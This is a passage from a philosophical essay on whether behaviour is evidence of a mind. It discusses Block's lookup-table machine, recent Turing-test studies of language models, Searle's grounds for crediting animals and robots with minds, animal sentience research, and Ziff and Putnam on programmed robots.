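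Harnad doesn't claim that passing his test would prove anything. The robot's behaviour would be compatible both with its having a mind and with its merely behaving as if it had one. He thinks this would be true even if the robot passed a stricter test that compared it with us down to the neurons and molecules. The only way to know would be to be the robot. He would still credit it with a mind for the sake of consistency, as defenders of the other minds reply do.

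### Block's lookup table

Good actors can fake pain, but it is much less obvious that anyone could fake intelligence. An actor who answered every question sensibly, for as long as anyone kept asking, would surely have to be intelligent. Block thinks the standard objections to behaviourism don't work for intelligence, so he designed a machine as a new objection. By intelligence he means having any thought or reason at all, so a machine without it could hardly understand what words mean.

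He grants the behaviourist a good deal before he starts. He supposes that we can say what makes a reply sensible without mentioning minds, and he speaks of a capacity to reply sensibly, so that paralysed people and people who are only pretending to be stupid still count as intelligent. Then he describes the machine:

1. Choose a length for the conversation, say an hour. Only so many sentences can be typed in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite too.
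2. A large and clever team with a very large grant picks out every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might give the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. The team records these conversations on tape and goes home.
4. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B.
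5. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, types out its fourth sentence, and carries on in this way until the hour is up.

In a smaller version, the team writes one reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each thing the interrogator might say next, and so on. The conversations form a tree, and the machine only has to follow its branches.

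If the team has done its job, the machine will reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the tape. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

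The machine is unintelligent because it only looks things up. Block says in a note that it would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers whose intelligence it could borrow.

The machine so far can only type, so Rachlin could complain that it doesn't behave like a human being. Block therefore extends it to a robot. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, sending their brains a series of pictures made of black and white dots. If the Martians were otherwise strikingly like us, nobody would call them unintelligent because of their eyes. But a given number of dots can form only a finite number of pictures, so the number of possible sequences of pictures in a given time is also finite. The same is true of the other senses if they deliver information in discrete steps. A team could then list every possible course of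 experience for a robot with such senses and record a suitable movement for each. The robot would act as intelligently as a person in every situation by looking up what to do.

Descartes thought that a machine would need a special arrangement for each thing it did, and that no machine could have enough of them. Block's machine has such arrangements, and Block stipulates that it has enough.

### How large is the table?

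Suppose an interrogator can say only 1,000 sensible things at each turn, and the conversation lasts 20 turns, or a few minutes. The tree needs 1,000 replies for the first turn. Each of these can lead to 1,000 further inputs, so the second turn needs a million replies and the third a billion. The last turn alone needs 1,000^20, or 10^60. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so storing each reply on a single atom would take billions of Earths.

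Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, which gives an even larger figure of 10^1500 conversations. In the tree version, only the interrogator's sentences multiply the branches. If the interrogator types half of the sentences, the number falls to 10^750, which is still far more than the number of particles in the universe.

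Critics object that such a machine is physically impossible. Block answers that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be logically impossible, like a married bachelor. If someone instead offers the claim as a law of human psychology, the machine doesn't violate any psychological law, even though it may violate physical ones.

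Block also tries to make the machine seem less impossible. He suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. The designers could also lower their standards. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as they do might manage with a smaller table and some of ELIZA's tricks. These suggestions are much weaker than his logical point, because each extra turn of conversation still multiplies the size of the table, and Block admits that the tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

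In 1978, in response to an early version of the paper, Dennett proposed an amendment that defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without letting the search for a reply grow exponentially. The lookup table would then not count as intelligent. Block replies that Dennett has conceded the argument, because he now judges intelligence partly by what goes on inside. I think Block is right where the claim that behaviour constitutes intelligence is concerned. The amendment also separates Dennett from Rachlin, who would have to credit the table with understanding for the same reason that he credited the cheese.

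### What the lookup table refutes

The example shows that an intelligent mechanism and an unintelligent one can produce the same behaviour. This refutes the claim that behaviour constitutes understanding. It also refutes the claim that behaviour proves understanding, if proof means that no exception is conceivable.

But behaviour may still be excellent evidence of understanding. Block's machine looks up its replies in a complete table of conversations, which would be too large to build. So when something talks sensibly for hours about whatever we like, we can be sure that it isn't using such a table. The table's size doesn't save behaviourism as a definition of understanding, but it is a good reason to expect a more interesting process inside. That process may still be only a better version of the uninteresting tricks that ELIZA used.

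The brain-simulating robot computes its replies instead of looking them up in a list written in advance. Its computer works out what each simulated synapse does next, and what the robot says depends on the result. Block thinks intelligence requires some richness in how a system processes information. He admits he can't say what this richness is, but simulating every synapse in a brain clearly involves more than searching through stored replies. His argument excludes machines that only look up their replies, without requiring everything intelligent to work as we do, which he would regard as chauvinism.

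Near the end of the paper, Block discusses machines that calculate what a particular person would do by simulating the particles in her body, her neurons or her psychology. He calls these only "arguably" unintelligent and says he has no space to complete the argument. For the psychological version, he imagines a tiny Chinese speaker inside the robot who uses a manual to work out which noises the person would make. In a note, he warns that intuitions about little men in robots are too easy to manipulate to be relied on alone. He also says in the note that some systems in which little people manipulate symbols would be intelligent, a claim Searle would reject.

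### Language models and the typed test

Since 2025, machines have passed Turing's narrower test in controlled experiments. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each interrogator talk with a person and a machine at the same time and then decide which was the person. Given suitable prompts, three language models passed at least 50 per cent of the time, so interrogators did no better than guessing.

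According to Particle.news' *Study Finds GPT‑4.5 Can Be Mistaken for a Human* (2026), the experiments consisted of 1,023 five-minute games. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73 per cent of its games when the researchers had told it to adopt a human-like persona, and in about 36 per cent when they had not.

The gap between these two figures is a problem for using the test as a measure of understanding. Telling GPT-4.5 to act like a person presumably doesn't double whatever understanding it has. The prompt changed how the model presented itself, and the interrogators responded to that.

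Five minutes is also a short time, and the participants spoke English. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) therefore ran a test in Finnish, a language for which models have less training data and whose spoken form differs markedly from the written one. They predicted that judges would do better than chance. Each of the 36 participants questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, and saw both answers side by side. There was no time limit, and games took 30 to 100 minutes. The judges gave a final verdict after asking at least three questions. Seventeen were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

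The researchers subtract the number of wrong verdicts from the number of right ones and divide by the total. The result is 0.03, where 1 means that every judge was right and 0 is the score expected from guessing. The model passed by their criterion. But with so few judges, the result is not very precise. Their figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.36, so Finnish judges in general might be noticeably better or worse than chance.

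The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. In 23 exchanges, a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and was right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Segersven and Henttonen had let the model write its own instructions, which were to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, forget details now and then, and try to seem ordinary rather than intelligent. They also had it match the length of the human's answers. A machine that follows such instructions well is good at passing for a person, and they conclude that the test measures credible membership of a particular social world, not intelligence in general.

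These models are far too small to contain a table like Block's, so their success doesn't show that a mechanism without intelligence can pass the test. It does count against Harnad's guess that a machine would need a robot's abilities to pass, though he had in mind conversations that could last a lifetime. A test among rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen describe may give his guess some support. In it, a language model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The robot in the combination reply would have to talk convincingly about both, and also be able to climb.

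## Why do we credit apes and dogs with minds, and is the robot like them?

Immediately after calling the robot a mechanical dummy, Searle says he finds it completely natural to credit apes, monkeys, dogs and other domestic animals with intentionality. Yet no dog could pass Turing's typed test. If we may credit a dog with a mind because of the way it fetches a ball, it seems unfair to refuse one to a robot that can fetch the ball and also talk.

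### Searle's two grounds

Searle says we credit animals with minds for roughly two reasons. We can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and we can see they are made of stuff similar to ours: "that is an eye, that a nose, this is its skin". We assume that mental states lie behind a dog's behaviour because it is coherent, and since the dog's body is like ours, we assume that mechanisms like ours produce those states.

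The robot behaves at least as coherently as a dog, and Searle says we would "certainly" make similar assumptions about its mind unless we had some reason not to. He thinks we have such a reason once we know that its behaviour comes from a program and that the causal properties of its material are irrelevant to what it does. Its behaviour would then no longer be evidence of a mind, and its material could not provide that evidence either, because it is unlike ours. Even if a neuroscientist explained everything a dog did in terms of nerve cells, the dog would still have the kind of brain that, in Searle's view, produces minds.

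Searle needs the remark about causal properties because he accepts that people instantiate any number of programs. Dogs presumably do too, so instantiating a program can't be enough to rule out a mind. He objects that the robot's program would have produced the same behaviour in any other material.

The eyes, noses and skin help Searle's case less, because they are on the outside. A good robot maker could supply all three, and a stranger might then mistake the robot for a living creature. Searle cares about the "causal stuff" underneath. Few dog owners have seen the inside of a dog, so most of us just assume that stuff is there when we see the outside.

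### What the apes did

Searle refers his readers to a 1978 issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* on cognition and consciousness in nonhuman species. Its best-known article is David Premack and Guy Woodruff's *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as reaching some bananas or getting out of a locked cage. Then they gave her a choice of photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a stick or a key, and she consistently chose the right one. Premack and Woodruff concluded that she recognised that the person had a problem and understood what he wanted.

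In the same issue, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues described two chimpanzees who had learned to use symbols on a keyboard. When one needed a tool to reach food, he asked for it by pressing its symbol, and the other handed it to him. The chimpanzees used the symbols to get tools they needed, so it would be odd to say they knew only the symbols' shapes, as the man in the Chinese room does. But the robot could also use symbols to get tools it needed.

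These results make it harder, but not impossible, to explain what apes do without mentioning beliefs and desires. Sarah had spent years among people and might just have learned that keys go with locks. The experiments also concerned only behaviour, so Searle had to rely on common knowledge about anatomy for the claim that apes are made of stuff like ours.

### The later essay

Searle returned to the subject in *Animal Minds* (1994, reprinted 2002), which opens with the claim that many species have consciousness, intentionality and thought processes. He defines thought processes as sequences of intentional states connected by some rational principle. His example is working out how to get a banana that is out of reach.

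According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Animal Minds*, Searle came to argue mainly from the animal's body. Many animals have eyes, ears, mouths and skin that look like ours, and we assume that these work on similar physiological principles. In our own case, stimulating such organs sets off processes that cause experiences. Similar causes have similar effects, so we conclude that dogs have similar experiences. Searle repeatedly stressed that behaviour is relevant to this conclusion only if we take it to come from physiological processes like our own. Radios, computers and toy dogs also do some of the things that conscious people do, but few people would credit them with experiences for that reason.

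This argument applies better to seeing and hearing than to believing and wanting, which are further removed from the sense organs. For beliefs and desires, Searle kept his earlier reason. If Fido keeps barking up a tree long after the cat is out of sight, we can't make sense of the barking unless we assume he still wants the cat and thinks it is up there.

On perception, this is a change from 1980, when Searle accepted a robot's human-like behaviour as a provisional reason for crediting it with a mind. Anyone who knows that something is a robot knows that it isn't flesh and blood, so in 1980 an unfamiliar material was apparently not enough to cancel that reason. By the 1994 standard, someone who knew that the robot was made of metal and plastic would have no grounds for thinking that it saw anything, even if she had never heard of its program. Searle's concession to the combination reply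 would then apply, for perception at least, only to people who mistook the robot for a living thing.

The two positions are closer than this suggests. Searle had already said in 1980 that when we credit the robot with a mind, we assume it has an inner mechanism capable of producing one. The later essay adds an account of what would justify that assumption.

Behaviour probably also matters more than Searle came to think. According to the encyclopedia entry, most people can see nothing like an ear on a bird's head, or like skin on a fish or an armadillo, yet they readily believe that birds hear and fish feel things. Presumably they believe this because birds respond to sounds and fish wriggle on hooks.

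In *Consciousness and Language*, a review of the collection, Proust (2003) reads the essay as giving behaviour a larger role. She reports that Searle credits animals with consciousness because their needs and actions are overwhelmingly analogous to ours. She also reports two defences of the claim that animals have intentional states, namely that they are conscious and that "they correct their beliefs all the time on the basis of their perceptions". Proust objects that these defences may not apply to the same animals, since a creature might be able to feel without being able to represent the world in a structured way, or the reverse.

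The remark about correcting beliefs doesn't distinguish dogs from robots. If the remark means that a dog changes course when it sees that the cat has moved, the robot does the same. If it means that the dog literally corrects its beliefs, we need to know that the dog has beliefs before we can use the remark as evidence.

### Dogs that can't talk

Some philosophers have denied that animals think because animals can't do things the robot could do easily. Descartes noticed that magpies and parrots have the organs for speech but never use words to express their thoughts, while people born deaf invent signs to do so. He concluded that animals don't speak because they have no thoughts to express. He also denied that they have reason, since they don't apply what they know to an open-ended range of new situations. A kingfisher diving for a fish allows for the way water bends light, but Descartes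 would have wanted to see it use the principle elsewhere.

In the twentieth century, Donald Davidson raised a subtler difficulty. We say that Fido believes the cat is in the tree. We could just as well say he believes the small furry object is in the tallest thing in the yard, and nothing Fido does seems to settle which description captures the way he thinks. Davidson held that we have too little evidence for such fine distinctions unless we can interpret some of a creature's behaviour as speech. He later argued that a creature must have the concept of belief to have any beliefs, and that it needs a language to have that concept.

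Searle's answer, as Proust quotes it, is that the dog can have mental representations even if no translation of them into our words is the correct one. That seems right, since a poem can mean something even if it has no single correct translation.

The robot, however, doesn't need this answer. It can say whether it means the cat or the small furry object. Searle thinks that animals without language can't think about money, marriages or the days of the week, but the robot would talk about all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who is sceptical about what we can learn from animals' behaviour, regards verbal report as the gold standard of evidence about consciousness. The robot would give us as many verbal reports as we wanted.

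So Searle can't argue that a dog's behaviour is better evidence of a mind than the robot's. He has to rely on what the dog is made of or on what we know about the robot's program.

### Four ways to infer an animal's mind

Philosophers and scientists have given several accounts of how we infer an animal's mind from its behaviour, and some support crediting the robot with a mind more strongly than others.

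Hume thought no truth was more evident than that beasts have thought and reason as well as men. He argued by analogy. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his argument, animals behave much as people do, and we know that associations among ideas cause the behaviour in people, so similar associations must cause it in animals. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan divided the inference into two steps. The first goes from my own mind, which I know by introspection, to other people's minds, and the second goes from people to animals.

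Hume's version has its own problem, because he defined a belief as a lively idea. Someone who looks down a railway line and then closes her eyes may have a lively idea of the rails meeting in the distance without believing that they meet. But the main objection to any such analogy is that similar behaviour can have different causes. LeDoux argues that a "defensive survival circuit", separate from the mechanisms of conscious experience, largely produces what we call fear responses in humans and other mammals. If so, I may be wrong about what causes my own behaviour, even before I compare it with a dog's.

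Judged by behaviour alone, the robot is more like us than the dog is, so the analogy gives us more reason to credit the robot with a mind. We have more reason to credit the dog only if we also compare bodies.

**Best explanation.** Searle's claim that we can't make sense of a dog without attributing beliefs and desires to it is closer to the idea that these states best explain what it does. Fodor and others have argued that we successfully predict what animals will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that this gives us provisional grounds for thinking they really have such states in their heads.

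The American psychologist Edward Tolman noticed that rats in a maze sometimes paused at a choice point, as if they were considering where each path would lead. Behaviourist theory at the time did not allow for such an explanation. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern recordings from rats' brains support the idea that they do simulate different courses of action, so the mental explanation held up when researchers looked inside the animal.

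The objection is that we may find a better explanation of the behaviour than a mind. Morgan himself warned against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour. In the 1870s, the biologist T. H. Huxley reported that a frog behaved in much the same way after he had severed its spinal cord or removed large parts of its brain. Searle argues that the program is the better explanation of the robot's behaviour. He may be wrong to treat the program and beliefs as rival explanations, because the program could also be what gives the robot beliefs.

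The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober has examined an argument from common ancestry, for instance in *Comparative Psychology Meets Evolutionary Biology* (2005). Suppose humans and chimpanzees both behave in a certain way, and a particular mental state causes the behaviour in humans.

1. If the same mental state causes it in chimpanzees, evolution had to produce that state only once, in an ancestor of both species.
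2. If something else causes it in chimpanzees, and the ancestor had neither cause, evolution had to produce two different causes separately.
3. Other things being equal, we should prefer the hypothesis that requires fewer changes.
4. So we have some reason to think that chimpanzees have the mental state too.

This argument is better than a simple analogy because it explains why similar behaviour should have a similar cause. But the second step depends on what the ancestor was like. If the ancestor already behaved this way for some non-mental reason, chimpanzees may have kept the old cause while humans acquired a new one, which would also take only one change. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* also notes that relatives can differ, since only humans can learn chess, and that this is consistent with evolution.

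Unlike apes and dogs, the robot shares no ancestors with us. Its defenders could reply that copying is just as good as ancestry, because the robot's program copies the synapses of a human brain, so its behaviour and ours have a common source. Searle would say that the engineers copied only the brain's formal structure, whereas a puppy inherits the biology as well.

In *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* (2016), Michael Tye starts from Newton's rule that we should assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. If an animal behaves as we do when we are in pain, we should prefer the hypothesis that it is in pain too, unless we have a reason to doubt it. Tye doesn't think every difference in the brain is such a reason. For example, he argues that fish's lack of a neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, isn't enough to defeat the hypothesis that they feel pain.

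In his 1994 argument, Searle infers similar experiences from similar causes, the organs and physiology, whereas Tye infers them from their effects, similar behaviour. Tye's rule therefore lets us presume that the robot has experiences, while Searle's argument doesn't.

The weakness of Tye's rule is that it doesn't specify what counts as a reason for doubt. Someone who thinks minds need flesh and blood will regard silicon as an excellent reason, while a functionalist will think it is no reason at all. The rule applies when there is no reason for doubt, but they disagree about whether this is such a case.

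### Octopuses, bees and Martians

Both of Searle's grounds for crediting animals with minds apply to dogs, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. We need cases where one is weaker or missing.

An octopus can solve problems and look after its wounds, but Searle also requires that it be made of stuff like ours. It has a large eye that resembles ours, but the two evolved separately, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than half a billion years ago. Its nerve cells work in much the same way as ours, but they are arranged very differently, with more than half of the roughly 500 million in its arms. It is unclear from Searle's phrase whether what matters is how the cells work or how they are arranged.

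Bees look even less like us, but some of their behaviour is surprisingly flexible. In one experiment that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, honey bees flew through an entry room and then had to choose a corridor. Some had learned to choose the corridor that matched the entry room's colour, and others the one that didn't. When the researchers replaced the colours with smells, the bees still followed the rule they had learned. This looks like the kind of transfer that Descartes said animals couldn't manage. Donald Griffin (2004), who did much to revive the scientific study of animal consciousness, also pointed to how flexibly swarming bees communicate about where to make their new home. He admitted that no single piece of evidence is absolute proof, but thought that such findings together made it significantly more likely that some animals have simple conscious thoughts and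 feelings.

Searle (1998) says in *How to study consciousness scientifically* that we don't know how far down the scale of animals consciousness goes, and that there is no use worrying about snails until we have an adequate scientific account of consciousness.

Searle's Martians, whose brains are made of different material, are harder to dismiss. He called it an empirical question whether they have intentionality, like whether something with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. The table compares the other cases with Martians who land, learn English and start to haggle over the price of fuel.

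| | Is its behaviour hard to make sense of without a mind? | Is it made of stuff like ours? |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | Yes, including a brain with the same basic anatomy |
| Octopus | Yes, in much of what it does | Partly: similar nerve cells in a very different arrangement |
| Bee | Disputed | Partly: similar nerve cells in a tiny brain |
| Martian | Yes | No |
| Robot | Yes, but in Searle's view only until we find the program | No |

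The Martian and the robot are equally unlike us in material. If that difference meant we shouldn't credit the Martian with a mind, we would have to refuse to credit beings with minds that, by Searle's own account, they may well have. It is much more plausible that we should credit the Martian with a mind, and this fits what Searle wrote in 1980. But then we can be justified in attributing a mind to something made of different material, and Searle's only remaining objection to the robot is that it runs a program. Crediting the Martian is also hard to reconcile with his 1994 view that behaviour is evidence of perception only when it comes from physiology like ours.

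The comparison with photosynthesis makes the question sound easier to settle than it is. A chemist can check whether a Martian plant makes sugar from light without deciding whether its pigment resembles chlorophyll. We have no similar test for intentionality. Searle holds that behaviour can occur without a mind, so the obvious test, checking how the Martian behaves, would not settle whether it has one.

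The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem about animals. Suppose scientists find that a process called XYZ is necessary and sufficient for intentional states in human brains, and that dogs have a similar process called PDQ. Is PDQ similar enough to give dogs intentional states? Searle will say that similar behaviour counts as evidence only if the underlying processes are relevantly similar, which is what we wanted to find out. The entry concludes that, on Searle's theory, we could find out only by temporarily swapping brains with animals, which is impossible.

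This is a little too pessimistic. If scientists came to understand why XYZ produces intentional states, they could check whether PDQ has the features responsible. Searle hopes for such an explanation, and compares it to our understanding of why the heart's contractions must pump blood. But an explanation that also covered Martians would have to leave out the chemistry and describe what their brains and ours have in common. Functionalists will suspect that the result would look a lot like a description of causal roles. Searle could reply that describing what these brains have in common wouldn't produce intentional states, just as describing what all pumps have in common doesn't pump anything.

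### How researchers judge sentience now

Scientists who study animals can't wait for a complete theory, because governments have to decide which animals to protect. They mostly ask about sentience, often defined as the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. Sentience is different from understanding, since a newborn baby can be in pain without understanding speech. But this research is the most developed example of combining evidence from behaviour and the nervous system.

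With mammals, the two kinds of evidence often support each other. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions that injured rats respond well to opiates. Monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex have impairments like those of people with blindsight, who can respond to things they say they can't see. In the 2012 Cambridge Declaration, a group of scientists stated that humans are not the only animals with the neurological substrates that generate consciousness. This is close to Searle's point that animals are made of similar stuff to us. But Marian Stamp Dawkins, a leading researcher on animal welfare, wrote in the same year that the mystery of consciousness was as deep as ever.

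The British government then needed advice about animals whose brains are much less like ours. Jonathan Birch and colleagues (2021), in their *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, examined more than 300 studies of animals such as octopuses, squid, crabs and lobsters. They used eight criteria:

- The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
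- It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses.
- Its nociceptors are connected to those regions.
- Painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own equivalents change its response to harmful stimuli.
- It trades off the avoidance of harm against other things it wants.
- It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
- It learns to associate harmful stimuli with other things, in ways that go beyond simply getting used to them or becoming more sensitive.
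- It values painkillers or anaesthetics when it is injured.

No single criterion is decisive, but the evidence is stronger the more of them an animal clearly meets. Birch and his colleagues found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and strong evidence in true crabs, and Parliament extended its new animal sentience law to both groups in 2022.

Robyn Crook (2021) injected octopuses with dilute acid and found that they then avoided the chamber where they had been injected. They came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic. A reflex to withdraw an arm wouldn't explain this. Matilda Gibbons and her colleagues (2022) found that bumblebees trade off heat against sweetness. The bees avoided uncomfortably hot feeders when cooler ones offered equally sweet sugar water, but put up with the heat to get something sweeter.

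In April 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. They wrote that there is strong scientific support for attributing conscious experience to mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They considered it irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect the animals. By their standard, people should take a bee's possible experiences into account without proof that it has any, or even the belief that it probably does.

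The robot easily meets the behavioural criteria. Because it behaves like a human in every way, it will nurse a burned hand, put up with a hot plate for a good enough meal and ask for an aspirin. But these criteria were meant for animals, which nobody had designed to imitate us.

The criteria about the nervous system raise the dispute about simulation again. The robot needs sensors that detect damage, and perhaps these are near enough to nociceptors. Whether it has brain regions that integrate information depends on whether simulated regions count. A local anaesthetic would not affect the robot, because the drug blocks channels in the membranes of nerve cells, and the robot has no such membranes. But its engineers could program the simulated nerve cells to stop firing whenever someone injected the drug into its arm, and the robot would then report that the arm had gone numb. A functionalist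 might accept that this meets the criterion, while Searle would say that the engineers had only simulated both the pain and the anaesthetic's effect.

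## Does learning that a program runs the robot cancel the evidence?

Searle thinks we should stop crediting the robot with a mind once we learn that a program runs it. Philosophers were arguing about this kind of discovery twenty years before he published the Chinese room argument. In *The Feelings of Robots* (1959), Paul Ziff denied that a robot could feel tired, reason or apologise, however well it imitated people who did. Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, quotes Ziff's main arguments and defends a similar view.

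Ziff argued partly from language. He held that only living creatures can literally have feelings and that robots aren't alive, so it is a contradiction to say that a robot feels tired. He also argued that because a robot is programmed, what it does will depend "on the whim of the man who makes it". As Long explains the argument, we could build a robot that acted tired after lifting a feather or cried out when gently caressed, and nobody would take the cry as a sign of pain. If the maker instead had the robot cry out when burned, the cry would be more appropriate, but it would still come from the maker's decision. Ziff concluded that there are no psychological truths about robots, only about the people who make them.

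According to Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, Ziff's argument drew objections from various philosophers but has received little attention in recent years, even though it doesn't depend on any particular technology. It would apply to the robot in the combination reply as well as to the machines of 1959.

### Putnam's reply

Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, took up arguments like these in *Robots* (1964). He imagined a robot called Oscar with the same psychology as a human being, meaning that the same psychological laws hold for both, not just that they behave similarly. The simplest analysis of Oscar's behaviour and ours therefore refers to the same preferences, beliefs and sensations. Putnam put the words for these states in quotation marks to avoid assuming that Oscar really has them, so Oscar has the "sensation" of red and "knows" that he has it.

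Putnam then considered three reasons for denying that Oscar is conscious:

- A robot plays its behaviour as a gramophone plays music. When we laugh at its joke, we are appreciating the programmer's wit.
- Someone could reprogram the robot at any time to behave in the opposite way, so it has no character of its own.
- The robot's "psychological" states are really just physical states, and ours are not.

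Putnam answered the gramophone argument by pointing out that a robot may be able to learn. Oscar might start out as helpless as a baby and grow up among people. His programmer would know the laws of his psychology but could predict his jokes no better than a psychologist can predict ours. (Block's machine that looks up its replies is different, because its programmers thought of all its puns.) As for reprogramming, surgeons might turn a criminal into a good citizen by operating on his brain. If they left him able to learn and change, perhaps back into a criminal, he would still be a person. The claim about physical states assumes that psychological words mean something different when we apply them to Oscar, which is the point in dispute.

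Putnam also objected more generally that all these arguments rely on two facts: someone made the robot, and it is a physical system whose behaviour its maker selected in advance. We might one day discover the same facts about ourselves. If superintelligent creators had built us and anticipated everything we say, the arguments would imply that we are not conscious.

The only argument Putnam credited to Ziff, from a conversation, is a different one about life. If something grows in my garden like a flower but turns out to be full of gears and vacuum tubes, I will call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. On this view, structure decides whether a thing is alive, and only living things can be conscious. Putnam replied that plants hardly behave at all, so we have little except structure to go by, but when something acts like a person, it is natural to give more weight to how its behaviour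 is organised. He also imagined two artefacts with the same psychology and the same design, one made of soft stuff like protoplasm and the other of hardware. He found it hard to believe that the meaning of "alive" forces us to call only the soft one conscious.

The story about superintelligent creators is a good reply to the claim that a programmed being can't be conscious, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that programmed behaviour isn't evidence of consciousness. If I learned about the creators, I would still believe that I was conscious, because I never based that belief on observing my own behaviour. But I do base my beliefs about other people's minds partly on what they say and do. If the creators had scripted all of that, I would have to ask what other grounds I had for those beliefs.

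### How a defeater works

A defeater is information that removes the support earlier evidence gave to a belief. If I learn that my neighbour's light is on a timer, I lose my reason for thinking he is at home, but I gain no reason to think he is out. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. If he rang me from Paris, I would have a positive reason to think he was out, which is a rebutting defeater. Searle needs only an undercutting defeater to answer the combination reply, but he needs a rebutting one to show that the robot is a dummy.

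Some invented figures make the difference clearer. Suppose that before we watch the robot, we think the probability that it understands what people say to it is 0.1. If it does understand, the probability that it will behave like a human for as long as we watch is 0.5. If it doesn't understand, that probability is 0.01.

Imagine 1,000 such machines. A hundred of them understand, and 50 of those behave like humans. The other 900 don't understand, but nine of those also behave like humans. So 59 machines behave like humans, and 50 of them understand. Seeing the robot behave like a human therefore raises the probability that it understands from 0.1 to 50/59, or about 0.85. Searle says that at this stage we would find it rational to credit the robot with a mind.

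Then we open the robot and find a program that guarantees its behaviour whether or not it understands anything. Given the program, the probability of the behaviour is 1 if the robot understands and also 1 if it doesn't. The behaviour therefore no longer favours either hypothesis. With U for understanding, B for the behaviour and G for the program:

P(U | B and G) = P(U | G)

All that remains is the probability that something running such a program understands. If machines that understand are just as likely to run the program as machines that don't, this probability is 0.1 again.

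Learning that a program runs the robot removes the support that its behaviour gave to the claim that it understands, but it doesn't give us any evidence that the robot lacks understanding. Someone who started with a probability of 0.5 that the robot understands would have gone up to 0.98 on seeing the behaviour and returned to 0.5 on finding the program, so she would have no reason to call the robot a dummy.

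However, the program may not be neutral evidence, and people will disagree about whether it is because they disagree about what programs can do. The table shows the final probability for four people who all started at 0.1.

| What she believes about the program | Probability that the robot understands |
|---|---|
| Anything that runs it understands | 1 |
| There is an even chance that anything that runs it understands, and otherwise it is neutral | 0.55 |
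| It is neutral | 0.1 |
| Machines without understanding are ten times as likely to run it | About 0.01 |

A functionalist who thinks the program reproduces the right causal roles will be close to the top of the table. Finding the program raises her probability that the robot understands from 0.85 to nearly 1. Searle must be near the bottom to call the robot a dummy. The discovery can't settle which of them is right, because both have made it.

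How we describe what we found also matters. I said that the program guarantees the behaviour whether or not the robot understands. A functionalist would object that this includes an impossible case, because nothing could run this program without understanding. When we open the robot, we can all see that a program guarantees the behaviour, but it is Searle's interpretation that the behaviour could occur without understanding.

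We learn very little from discovering merely that some program runs the robot. The program might be an enormous table of replies or a detailed simulation of a brain, and the robot's behaviour is still useful evidence about which it is. Long discusses a case where a discovery does seem to settle the matter. Wittgenstein had remarked that we can't make sense of a stone being in pain, but that when we look at a wriggling fly, pain seems able to get a foothold. Long imagines a toy scarab that runs on a watch battery and crawls realistically over the table. Once we realise it isn't a real beetle, he says, its movements give us no foothold at all. He is surely right about the toy, but it has very little going on inside it, so the case is a poor guide to what we should think on finding a simulation of every synapse in a brain.

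### Neurons explain behaviour too

The parity objection is that if finding a program cancels the evidence for the robot's mind, finding neurons ought to cancel the evidence for ours. A friend sees me, raises her arm and says hello. A neuroscientist with a complete account of her nerve cells could explain how light from my face led her arm and lips to move, without mentioning that she recognised me or wanted to greet me. Nobody would conclude from this explanation that she did neither.

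Searle claims that any independent account of the robot's behaviour would stop us attributing intentionality to it. This claim faces a serious problem, because applied to people it would deprive them of minds as soon as neuroscience was complete. Putnam had already assumed, for the sake of argument, that whenever there is a psychological explanation of an action, there is also a physical and chemical explanation of the body's movements. The two kinds of explanation needn't compete.

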